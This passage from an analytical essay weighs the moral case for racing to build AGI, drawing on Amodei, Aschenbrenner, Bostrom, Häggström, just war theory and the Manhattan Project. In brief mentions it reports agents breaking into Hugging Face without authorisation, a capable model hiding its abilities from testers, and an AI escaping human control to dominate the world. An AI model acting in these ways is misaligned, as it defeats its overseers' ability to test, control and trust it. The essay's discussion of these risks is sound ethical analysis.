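Amodei calls his plan for this an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would first gain a lead by securing its supply of chips, developing AI quickly and denying its adversaries the equipment they need. It would then use AI to achieve military superiority, while offering the benefits of AI to every country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. He compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, and would eventually do better to accept the same offer than to keep competing with the democracies.

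He hopes the result could be an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States as the only superpower. Democracies could also help dissidents by providing information and AI services that dictators could not block. He imagines everyone carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia and wrote about how to break dictators' psychological hold over people.

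Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention two ways a democratic winner might behave well. It could avoid interfering too much with other states, or it could spread liberal democracy and make it secure. These aims conflict, though the moral case sounds most attractive when it promises both. A winner that left China alone would leave the Chinese people under a dictatorship, and one that tried to free them might have to threaten or fight a nuclear power. Amodei's offer of shared benefits is meant to avoid this choice, but it would require China's rulers to accept a bargain that could end their rule.

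History gives the second premise some support. The United States did not set out to conquer the world during its brief nuclear monopoly or after 1991, when much of eastern Europe became democratic. But in 2003 it invaded Iraq over the objections of close allies, and Britain and France held elections at home for decades while ruling colonies whose people had little or no say. Elections protect voters much better than they protect foreigners. Still, Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union treated the people they conquered far worse than most democracies have. A democracy would probably use dominance better than an autocracy would, but it might still use it badly.

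### Would the winner remain a democracy?

Aschenbrenner hopes that the winner can "rely on the wisdom of the Framers", who designed the American constitution to stop any one person from gaining too much power. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, if the United States stayed democratic. They doubt that it would stay democratic, because the few people in control of a superintelligence could overcome Congress and the courts as well as foreign armies.

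Constitutional checks work partly because a president needs many other people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, officials can resign or talk to the press, and a court's ruling has force because enough people will carry it out. If AI replaced those people, it would have to refuse illegal orders too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a superintelligence would need to follow moral or constitutional principles that took priority over its operators' instructions. Someone would have to choose those principles, and developers would have to make the AI follow them reliably. A country racing in secret would have little time for either task, and the public would have no say.

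Amodei agrees with much of this. He fears the Chinese Communist Party most, but he ranks democracies with advanced AI second, ahead of AI companies such as his own. He compares democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which people need to fight disease but which can turn on the body. He mainly fears that too few people will have their "fingers on the button", so that a handful could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

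Existing laws may not prevent this. Amodei suggests that the American government could probably record conversations in public places without violating the constitution. Until now the recordings would have been of limited use, because nobody could listen to them all. AI could transcribe and compare them to estimate the loyalty of most citizens. He would therefore ban mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, perhaps through a constitutional amendment. He also suggests that branches of government other than the executive help oversee the most dangerous uses of AI.

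These are sensible protections, but they would probably take years to adopt. Three-quarters of the states must ratify an amendment, for example. The current president also seems to see little need for them. Rendall and colleagues cite a September 2026 New York Times report headlined "Trump says a smart president is all that's needed to rein in A.I." The Framers wanted checks on power because they did not want to depend on the president being wise.

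The risk of a coup weakens the second premise without refuting it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a small group would seize control of a victorious democracy and rule as badly as the autocracy would have. The expected advantage of a democratic victory then falls by 30%, and it disappears only if such a coup is certain. But the moral case depends on this advantage being large enough to justify a dangerous race, and every reduction makes that less likely.

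Sharing control with allies might reduce the risk. If several governments had to approve any major use of the superintelligence, a coup in one of them would not be enough to control it. Each ally would need the power to block a decision, since a right to be consulted would not stop a determined president. Allies have some bargaining power now, because the most advanced chips come from Taiwan and the machines that make them come from the Netherlands. They may lose it once the United States has a superintelligence that can design replacements, so they would have to insist on shared control beforehand. Negotiating that would slow the project, and an American government determined to be first might refuse.

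### The view from other countries

About four in five people live outside the United States and China. If either country gained a decisive strategic advantage, these people would live under a power they could not vote out. Many might still prefer American dominance to Chinese dominance, since American voters and journalists sometimes object when their government mistreats foreigners. But even they may prefer that neither country dominate.

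Even US allies have reason to worry about the US winning. A course at Aalborg University in Denmark that assigns Aschenbrenner's chapter asks students whether their country should "align fully with US approaches", seek European autonomy or take a position in between. Danes have a practical reason to consider this. In January 2025, shortly before returning to office, Trump refused to rule out using military force to gain control of Greenland, a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom. A Dane might agree with Aschenbrenner that dictatorships are dangerous and still not want the US to become too powerful for its allies to resist.

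Sharing the benefits of AI would make American dominance more acceptable, particularly to poor countries. But the coalition in Amodei's plan would offer these benefits in exchange for political support. A government that depended on the coalition for medicines and economic growth could hardly refuse, even if its citizens disliked the coalition's policies. Amodei acknowledges a similar difficulty when he asks how to respect self-determination while persuading poor countries' governments to adopt AI that could help them manage their economies. An unconditional promise to share the benefits would respect self-determination more, although nobody could force a dominant power to keep it.

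Chinese commentators describe the race as an attempt to preserve American power. In the article by Qi, the trade researcher Li Yong says American companies and politicians treat AI as the key to whether "US global hegemony can continue". Another researcher, Zhou Mi, says Americans expect other countries to treat them the way America would treat others if it were ahead. The article appeared in a state newspaper, so it shows which arguments the Chinese government is happy to publish. It is weak evidence of what Chinese people would prefer, and those who suffer most from repression cannot safely tell a reporter that they hope America wins.

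The Chinese government has an obvious interest in calling American dominance selfish, but Zhou's complaint has some force, because each side can tell itself that the world will be safer in its hands. The physicist Max Tegmark observes that people who want to race to superintelligence safely typically argue that it is inevitable, so their own group had better build it. They may be right in a particular case, but people tend to think well of their own group, so an American's confidence that America should win is weak evidence that the rest of the world would benefit.

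Making the moral case in public can also increase the danger. Katzke and Futerman note that phrases such as "robust military superiority" and "eternal 1991" give China and Russia good reason to fear for their security. The rulers of both countries remember 1991 as the year the Soviet Union fell apart. If they believed that an American project would do the same to their own countries, they might risk a war to stop it.

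### Better than what?

"The world would be better off if a democracy won" could mean that a democratic victory would be better than an autocratic one, better than a world that nobody dominates, or worth the added risk that humans will lose control of AI. Supporters of racing have given good reasons for the first of these claims, but a case for racing usually needs more than that.

Invented figures can illustrate how much this matters. Suppose a world that nobody dominates is worth 100, dominance by a democracy 80, dominance by an autocracy 30, and a loss of control that ends humanity 0. Suppose also that the United States and China are equally likely to win if the United States holds back, and that racing raises the US chance to 80%. The table shows the expected value of each choice as the assumptions change. It leaves out any danger that exists whether or not the United States races.

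| Assumptions | Hold back | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is certain to win, and racing adds no danger | 55 | 70 |
| Racing also adds a 10% chance of loss of control | 55 | 63 |
| Holding back also has a 50% chance of leaving nobody dominant | 77.5 | 63 |

In the first row, only the difference between the two winners matters, and racing is clearly better. Racing is also better in the second row, and would remain so until the added chance of losing control reached about 21%. In the third row, holding back is better, and with these values it is better whenever it has more than about an 18% chance of leaving nobody dominant. That threshold falls to about 9% if there is also a 30% chance that a small group would seize power in the winning democracy.

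Someone can accept the first row without concluding that the United States should race. Amodei, who wants both slower development and tighter chip controls, told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too. But if export controls could keep the democracies ahead while they developed AI cautiously, racing would add danger without making their victory much more likely.

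Whether anyone gains dominance may depend on what the leading countries do. The possibility that nobody will dominate is easy to overlook because the first premise rules it out. Aschenbrenner's own argument for freedom gives him a reason to prefer a world with several independent powers. If nobody knows the right values, it is safer for many countries to try different ones than for a single country, even a democracy, to decide what everyone else may do.

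Amodei has a serious reply. He warns that even if nobody wins, the world could divide into spheres of power like those in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with AI keeping each population under permanent control. If that makes a world without a winner worth only 60, holding back can never be worth more than the 63 for racing in the table. But the 80 for democratic dominance assumes that the winner would end repression abroad. If it left other governments alone, much the same repression would continue, so its dominance should also be worth no more than 60. Racing would then be worth about 49, less than the 60 for a world without a winner. The reply is therefore strongest for someone who expects the winner to use its power to free people in other countries, but doing so might start a war.

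Whether a democracy or an autocracy wins the race matters least if humans lose control of the AI. If a superintelligence no longer obeyed anyone, having been built by Americans would not make it respect the American constitution. Rendall and colleagues observe that a state with superintelligence might put itself at the top of a world hierarchy, but that an AI that escaped human control might take that place instead.

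Andreessen avoids this comparison by denying the danger. He argues that because AI is not alive, it has no goals and will not decide to kill people. But AI can do harm that nobody intended without being alive. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without OpenAI's authorisation, whether or not they wanted anything in a human sense.

Amodei and Aschenbrenner both take the danger seriously, so they need to show that preventing a Chinese victory is worth the extra risk. The horror of AI-enabled dictatorship is not enough to show this, because human extinction would be permanent too. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique of his essays, draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who argued that governments failed to eliminate threats to humanity in the twentieth century because they put defending their own nations first. The critique accuses Aschenbrenner of encouraging the same mistake.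 He does speak for the whole free world, not only his own nation, but a threat to its freedom is different from a threat to everyone's survival, and a policy that reduces one may increase the other.

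## Do the lives earlier AGI might save justify haste?

Another moral argument for speed is that tens of millions of people die every year, mostly from disease and old age. If AGI would cure disease and slow ageing, building it sooner would save lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in a 2025 book that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since most people now alive have only a few decades left.

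This argument favours reaching AGI sooner, whoever builds it. A cure for Alzheimer's disease would help the same patients whether American or Chinese AI discovered it, as long as the winner shared it. Bostrom's paper sets aside the question of who should lead. An American who wants to race for these patients' sake must therefore show that racing would bring the world safe AGI sooner, though perhaps only slightly. If a Chinese company would otherwise have built the same thing three months later, the race prevents at most three months of deaths. Chip controls and other attempts to slow a rival may even lead to more deaths, because they can delay the arrival of safe AGI, and so could a war that the race provoked.

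### How much risk is a year worth?

About 63.1 million people die each year, or 173,000 a day, according to IndexMundi's *World Deaths Clock*, which uses United Nations projections. Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026) uses the same projections and gives a world population of 8.30 billion, so about 0.76% of people die each year.

Suppose AGI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived. Bringing it forward by a year would save 0.76% of the people now alive, while each extra percentage point of extinction risk would kill 1% of them on average. If only these people count, and their lives count equally, arriving a year earlier justifies at most about three-quarters of a percentage point of added extinction risk. A race that added 10 points would have to bring AGI forward by about 13 years to be justified. The required gain would be slightly smaller if we account for people now alive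 dying at a higher rate as they age.

If AGI prevented only half of these deaths, reaching it a year sooner would be worth 0.38 points. Progress in ordinary medicine would also lower the figure. Bostrom says that if people became confident of a 90% drop in age-related decline within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for AGI. But a lag between AGI and its cures would not weaken the argument much, because if cures always reached patients ten years after AGI, delaying AGI by a year would still delay the cures by a year.

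Counting years of life instead of lives makes little difference if AGI restores old people to youthful health, because the people it saves would then have as long to live as anyone else. The result changes if AGI adds only ten years to each life. Bostrom estimates that people now have about 40 years left on average, so each of them would lose 50 years in an extinction. Each person who died during a year's delay would lose ten. On these figures, getting AGI a year sooner justifies only about 0.15 percentage points of extra extinction risk.

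Two other considerations favour speed. AGI might make life better as well as longer. If it doubled the quality of everyone's remaining 40 years without adding to them, getting it a year earlier would justify 1.25 points of extra risk. McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay also prolongs humanity's exposure to other dangers, such as engineered diseases, that a superintelligence might reduce. If those dangers carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, the basic figure would rise from 0.76 to 0.86 points. None of these adjustments comes close to justifying 10 points of extra risk to get AGI a year earlier.

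People also differ widely from this average. Bostrom puts the annual death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries at 0.05–0.08%, so a year's haste would justify less than a tenth of a percentage point of added risk for them. A man with a 10% chance of dying this year could accept almost 10 points if he cared only about his own survival. Prudence and morality can therefore conflict, since an elderly president might gain from a race that shortened most citizens' lives. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, similarly finds that people who care only about their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be best for humanity.

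Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the worst off favours speed, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He rejects a view that favours delay, on which it is bad to die before about seventy but not much better to live far beyond that age. One of his reasons is that old people seem to disagree. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

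### Now, later or never?

Some published estimates of acceptable risk are far higher than three-quarters of a percentage point. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise average remaining life from 40 years to about 1,400. Building it immediately would then increase life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%, because even a 3% chance of living 1,400 years is worth about 40 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

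The economist Charles Jones reaches lower limits on acceptable risk in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He finds that a society with fairly typical attitudes to risk should accept only a 2–5% chance of extinction in return for 10% annual growth, because people value extra income less as they get richer. If AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk would rise to 25–30%, since extra years of life don't lose value so quickly.

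Both calculations compare AI now with no AI ever. They are relevant to a permanent ban, but the alternative to racing is usually a delay, and most people alive today would still be alive after a short one. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best if it lowers the risk.

Bostrom does model delay. Let p be the risk of extinction if people launch superintelligence today, r the rate at which safety research reduces that risk, m₀ the current death rate, and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch. The wait that maximises life expectancy is

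t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or no wait at all if the result is negative. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5% a year. That produces the right average of 40 remaining years, but it is more than three times the actual death rate. Most people have decades left, so few of them would die during a short delay, and the model exaggerates what such a delay would cost. The table compares waits from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with those the same formula gives at the actual death rate.

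| Risk if launched now | Yearly fall in risk | Best wait at 2.5% mortality | Best wait at 0.76% mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 20 years |

The last column somewhat overstates the longer waits, again because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Still, when the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, using the actual death rate lengthens the wait from months to about a decade. Someone who thinks the risk is already low and that safety research progresses slowly can argue for launching at once.

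Much therefore depends on how much risk a year of safety research removes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing top human experts in 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control. If the developer first devotes up to a year to safety research and then follows the same path, the risk falls to 8%. After a year's wait, the developer's computing power has grown enough that capability research can keep its original pace with an eighth of it instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research and customers.

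If loss of control killed everyone, the delay in this scenario would save almost 90 times as many lives as it lost. But Gan based the scenario on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. If the benefit were a hundred times smaller, haste would save more lives.

Governments can also pay for safety without delaying AGI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations are given no weight. For the United States, that is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026). In about a third of Jones's simulations the best amount is zero, because the risk is negligible or the money would not reduce it. But a government that says it is racing to save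 lives should at least be willing to spend heavily to make the race safer.

### Fast to AGI, then a pause

Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers have an AGI to study. Progress might be very rapid for weeks or months and fast for about another year, then slow as researchers run out of easier problems. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is therefore what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully.

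Racing helps with the first part of this advice but makes the second part harder, because a developer in a close race can't easily stop. Bostrom suggests that if the United States and China were nearly tied, they might both suspend large training runs for a fixed period. A government that followed his reasoning would want such an arrangement in place before it hurried.

Pauses can go wrong too. If one comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would be useful. Chips and algorithms could keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends. Those in charge could also keep finding reasons to wait. Suppose superintelligence offers 1,400-year lives at a 10% risk of extinction, and a one-year pause has a 5% chance of becoming permanent. The pause would then have to cut the extinction risk by about 5 points to be worthwhile,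 compared with less than one point if it were certain to end on time.

Because of complications like these, Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy. Readers may take it as a recommendation anyway. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarised it in his newsletter under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it" (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*).

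### Do future people count?

So far only people now alive have counted. Bostrom calls this a person-affecting perspective and contrasts it with an impersonal one, which also counts people who may or may not come into existence. Extinction is far worse on the impersonal view because it also prevents all future lives. There were 132 million births in 2025, according to Our World in Data's *Births and deaths* (2023). If births continued at that rate for only 1,000 years, extinction would prevent 132 billion lives. Developing AGI a year earlier would then justify less than 0.05 percentage points of added extinction risk. If each future person counted for only a tenth as much as someone now alive, it would justify about 0.3 points.

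Bostrom himself has argued that the future could be worth far more than this. In *Full speed ahead!*, a critique of the timing paper, Haggstrom recalls Bostrom's 2013 claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Fewer people than that die in a year, so by that estimate almost any real gain in safety would justify a year's delay.

Jones seems to reach the opposite conclusion. When he gives more weight to the future, the extinction risk he would accept for halving the death rate rises above 90%, because so many future generations would live longer. But here too he is comparing AI now with no AI ever. If AGI arrived a few years late, almost all of those generations would still have the longer lives, whereas extinction would prevent them from living at all.

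Someone who counts only existing people can still care about more than how long and how well they live. After Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Others pointed out that AI might leave people alive in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. Haggstrom thinks most people would find it absurd to risk everyone's death for a chance to live to 1,000. Jones's model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, but he notes that many people feel the extinction risk is worse.

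Bostrom replied on LessWrong that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. He added that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on distant generations. He is probably right about governments, but spending less on future people is very different from being indifferent to whether any exist.

Some effective altruists defend speed even on an impersonal view. They argue that utilitarians need not treat replacement by AI like an asteroid impact, because an asteroid might leave nobody to have a good life, whereas AI could build a civilisation of its own. If those AI systems were conscious or had preferences that mattered morally, a utilitarian should care about their welfare as much as ours. Preferring a human future simply because it is human would be prejudice in favour of our own species. On this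 view, it would still be terrible for everyone now alive to die, but the calculation would return to about three-quarters of a point for each year of haste.

Critics reply that our descendants will probably share more of our values than AI would, because they will inherit our biology and culture. Defenders of speed answer that AI will also learn from human culture, and that a strict utilitarian cares about welfare, whoever's values produce it. But nobody knows whether future AI will be conscious or value anyone's happiness, which should worry even a strict utilitarian. Defenders of speed say this uncertainty also means an AI civilisation could turn out better than ours. It is still a reason to wait, because if humanity survives, it can create happy AI minds later, when it may understand consciousness better, but it could not undo its own replacement by AI that felt nothing.

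## May anyone take this risk on everyone's behalf?

A policy can be wrong even if it saves more lives than it takes. A surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor for organs that would save five patients, even though four more people would live. Racing to AGI is a harder case because it would expose everyone to a risk of death rather than kill anyone for certain, and almost everything people do exposes someone to some risk. Whether racing is permissible therefore depends on what makes some of these risks acceptable.

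### Why is driving allowed?

If everyone had an absolute right not to be put at risk, nobody could drive a car or walk a large dog. One answer is that people do have a right not to be put at risk, but others may override it if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits each person. Driving roughly fits. The risk is small, since traffic kills about one American in 8,500 each year. Most people who bear the risk also impose it. Drivers need licences, must obey speed limits and usually have to carry insurance.

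Some people inside AI companies think the risk from AI is much larger. Evan Hubinger, who helps lead alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. A 10% chance is about 85 times an American's risk of dying on the roads over ten years. Racing would cause only part of that risk, but even one extra percentage point would be more than eight times the road risk. Others think the danger is close to zero, and on their estimates racing would pass this test.

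Racing is harder to defend on grounds of reciprocity. A review in Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, criticises the philosopher John Oberdiek for separating people who impose risks from people who suffer them, since most of us do both whenever we drive or walk down a street. If the benefits are also widely shared, the reviewer thinks it may be too strict to condemn such risks. But a Kenyan farmer would bear the risk of American or Chinese AGI without imposing any comparable risk in return. The developers would bear the risk too, which suggests that they are sincere, but this doesn't entitle them to impose it on others, just as a drunk driver isn't entitled to endanger other people because he also endangers himself.

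Sharing the benefits would make the exchange fairer, but few Americans seem to expect it. In a June 2026 survey, 51% said AI would widen the gap between rich and poor countries and 7% said AI would narrow it, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026).

Racing also conflicts with regulation almost by definition. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, reports that Trump has said technology leaders signed a "constitution" to police themselves. But the people racing to develop AGI should not set their own limits.

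Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, asks what society owes to people severely harmed by risky activities that benefit everyone else. Extinction poses a further difficulty because, although a driver's insurer can compensate an injured pedestrian, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation after an extinction.

Endörfer works within contractualism, which judges a principle by whether anyone could reasonably reject it. Some contractualists judge a risk by each person's prospects before it is taken. On that view, a healthy woman of twenty could reject a race that made her likely to die sooner, even if it increased average life expectancy.

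### The taxi and the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks his passengers, a family of three, whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would refuse.

Writing before OpenAI released GPT-5, Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman deciding whether to release it. In Altman's case, nobody knows the probability of catastrophe, and the possible benefits and harms are both vastly greater. The driver also asks permission, whereas Altman has asked few if any of the people he might endanger. Häggström thinks these differences give Altman even more reason for restraint than the driver has.

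OpenAI released GPT-5, and no catastrophe followed. This doesn't refute Häggström's argument, because a driver can act recklessly and still arrive safely. But it is some evidence that the risk from that model was low, and his argument depends on the risk being high enough to matter.

He finds one precedent in the Manhattan Project. Before the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion, physicists on the project worried that the heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The reaction could spread around the world if fusion heated the air faster than the air lost energy as radiation. They calculated that the losses would always be greater. Yet Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller ended their report on the subject by calling further work "highly desirable".

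Häggström presents this as a doubt that the project's leaders overrode. But the report dates from 1946, a year after the test, so its last sentence is weak evidence of what they believed when they ran it. Arthur Compton reportedly said later that he would have stopped the project if the odds of disaster had been worse than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, insisted that the calculation had shown that ignition was impossible. Hubinger's estimate for AI is more than 30,000 times higher than Compton's limit.

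The physicists also had a theory from which they could calculate the answer. AI developers rely mainly on tests, which Häggström thinks can't replace such a calculation. No set of tests covers every situation a model will encounter, and a capable model might hide its abilities from the testers. Testers also have to run the model before they know whether doing so is safe.

He therefore puts the burden of proof on developers, as does *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), which questions whether general intelligence is good for a species in the long run. A defender of racing could reply that scientists normally place this burden on whoever claims a danger exists. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, explains why practical decisions need a different standard. Someone who has carefully checked a revolver may say he knows it is empty, but can still reasonably object when another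 person points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, because the higher stakes require more evidence.

No developer can prove that the risk is zero, so somebody must decide how much is tolerable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest chance of extinction a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. The risks are probably not independent, but several companies in a race could release 35 models quickly.

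The taxi differs most from the race in what the driver hopes to gain. Aschenbrenner would say that the passengers are fleeing armed men, not trying to save five minutes. If so, jumping might be right even if some passengers were too frightened to agree.

### Does holding back also impose a risk?

A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, can object that restraint also puts people at risk without their consent. A woman with cancer has not agreed to wait for a cure, and nobody in Taiwan has agreed to a greater chance of Chinese dominance. Requiring everyone's consent to every risk would also give each person a veto. Häggström accepts this and says such a rule would have halted the technological progress that made people rich. He asks instead for democratic consent from the population as a whole.

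The usual answer to the consequentialist is that doing harm is worse than allowing it. The United States will have killed people in Kenya if it races and loses control of its AI, whereas if it holds back and China conquers Kenya, China will have done the harm. Likewise, a surgeon must let five patients die rather than kill a visitor whose organs would save them.

Some consequentialists find this distinction between causing deaths and failing to prevent them unconvincing, particularly because the victims are no better off for having died of someone's omission. Restraint can also involve more than omission. A government that forbids a laboratory to develop a cure is stopping someone else from helping patients, which is more like blocking an ambulance than failing to drive one. Even so, blocking help can be permissible when the help would endanger other people, as when police stop an ambulance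 that is about to drive through a crowd.

A government has a duty to protect its own citizens, so it can't excuse their conquest by saying that it merely allowed it. But that duty doesn't justify every risk to other people. A bodyguard must take risks for his client that a passer-by need not, yet he still may not fire through a crowd of bystanders to reach an attacker. If the American government races to develop AGI, Kenyans are among the bystanders.

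Few people think the distinction holds regardless of the consequences. Most would accept a small risk to a bystander to save a city. The difficult cases lie in between, and philosophers writing about war have discussed many of them.

### The tests for harm in war

Just war theory is a tradition of thought about when and how states may fight. It accepts that a state may sometimes endanger innocent people, but only for a just cause, as a last resort, and when the harm is necessary and proportionate.

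The standard just cause for war is defence against an attack that has begun or is imminent. Most just war theorists reject preventive war, which a state fights because a rival may become dangerous later. Fear of what China might do with a future superintelligence resembles the usual reason for a preventive war. But racing is closer to building weapons than to using them, and states may arm themselves against distant threats. Racing needs a stronger justification than ordinary rearmament only because it endangers the rest of the world.

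Harm is necessary only if no less harmful means would achieve the same end. It is a last resort only if the state has seriously considered the peaceful alternatives, though the state need not try hopeless ones. Careful development behind export controls and an offer of equal limits, verified by inspection, do not look hopeless. Roussel and colleagues show that a joint pause can serve both states' interests if they fear a catastrophe enough. A government that rejects global regulation, as Trump did in November, can hardly claim to be racing as a last resort.

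Proportionality compares the expected harm with the expected good. Suppose racing adds five percentage points to the chance of extinction but cuts the chance of a permanent worldwide dictatorship by 20 points. The expected death toll from the added extinction risk would be about 415 million, roughly five times that of the Second World War. Racing would be proportionate only if the dictatorship was at least a quarter as bad as extinction. Many people would say it was, so racing could be proportionate on these invented figures.

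A defender of racing could add that nobody intends to lose control of AI. Under just war theory, soldiers may not target civilians, but they may sometimes cause civilian deaths that they foresee and do not intend. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political theorist Michael Walzer argues that good intentions are not enough and that soldiers must also try to reduce the danger to civilians, even at greater risk to themselves. By the same reasoning, a government should accept a somewhat greater chance of losing the race to protect people in other countries. A racer that gives up caution to improve its own chances does the opposite.

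### Supreme emergency

Walzer's book also contains the best defence for a country that fails some of these tests. He thinks a state may break the rules of war, even by deliberately killing civilians, in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he takes from Winston Churchill. The danger must be imminent and far worse than an ordinary defeat. His main example is Nazism, though he hesitantly extends the exception to a single nation facing enslavement or extermination.

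Walzer thinks Britain may have been justified in bombing German cities early in the war, when it was fighting almost alone and had few other ways to strike back. The bombing continued until 1945, long after the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war and a Nazi victory had become unlikely. He condemns this later bombing, which caused most of the deaths.

A dictatorship that could use AI to rule the world forever would be horrifying enough to qualify. The argument's weak point is that the threat may not be imminent. China may not be racing, and even if it is, its lead might not be decisive. A president would have a much better case if China were known to be weeks from a system that could disarm the United States and had refused every offer of mutual limits.

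Even that president would be risking the lives of everyone the race was meant to protect. Churchill did not face this difficulty, because bombing German cities could not have killed the British, the Americans and everyone else whom an Allied victory was supposed to save. Walzer's exception lets leaders sacrifice some innocent people so that a community can survive. It is hard to extend that exception to a gamble with every community at once, unless holding back would be nearly as likely to destroy them.

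The exception is also easy to abuse, because leaders easily believe that their own emergency is supreme. Bessent's remark that there is "no day after tomorrow" if China wins describes such an emergency. A government that invokes the exception should have evidence good enough to persuade people who do not already want to race.

### The bomb after Germany

The Manhattan Project began out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists, had stayed in Germany. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt of the danger. In 1942 the German army concluded that it could not build a bomb in time to affect the war, but the Allies did not know this.

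In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. Around then Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, heard that the Germans had abandoned their project. He had joined because he feared a German bomb, so he asked to leave, and he left on Christmas Eve. He seems to have been the only scientist who quit the project for reasons of conscience.

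In a 1985 essay, Rotblat recalled why others stayed. Many were curious to see whether their predictions were right and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He believed that most had no moral scruples about the bomb. He was writing forty years later and may have remembered his own motives more favorably than his colleagues' motives.

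Ending the war with Japan was a serious reason to continue, but Japan was not close to building a bomb, so this was not the reason many of the scientists had started. Few of them seem to have reconsidered. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, later said they had never worked harder to speed up the project than after Germany surrendered.

This history partly supports those who want to race today. In 1939 the fear of Germany was reasonable, and waiting for proof could have been disastrous if the Germans had succeeded. The history gives much less support to continuing whether or not the threat remains. The emergency that justified the project had largely disappeared more than two years before the Allies found out, and by then the project had acquired other purposes. Rotblat recalled General Leslie Groves, its military head, saying in early 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue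 the Soviets. A government that races out of fear of China should therefore keep looking for evidence that its fear is mistaken, and decide in advance what it would do if it found any.

### When the most optimistic person decides

Rotblat could leave the project but could not stop it. A single AI developer, by contrast, can release a dangerous system even if every other developer thinks this would be a mistake. In 2016 Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, because the action goes ahead if even one member judges it worthwhile.

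Suppose releasing a certain AI system would do more harm than good, and that each developer able to build it has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. With one developer, the chance of a mistaken release is 16%, but it rises to about 58% with five who judge independently and about 82% with ten. This can happen even if none of them is selfish or careless. In reality the chance would rise more slowly, because developers who read the same research and hire from the same laboratories would make overlapping errors.

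Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should defer to the group, for example by acting only if most of its members agree. In the example with five developers, the chance of a majority making the mistake is only about 3%. Giving each developer a veto would reduce that chance further, but the most pessimistic developer would then decide, and the group would miss many good opportunities. Racing makes deference harder, because the rivals whose approval a company is waiting for may want to overtake it.

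### What do people say they want?

Developers are also poorly placed to decide for everyone, because they chose their work partly out of optimism about AI. Polls give some idea of what other people would agree to, although the answers depend on how the questions are worded.

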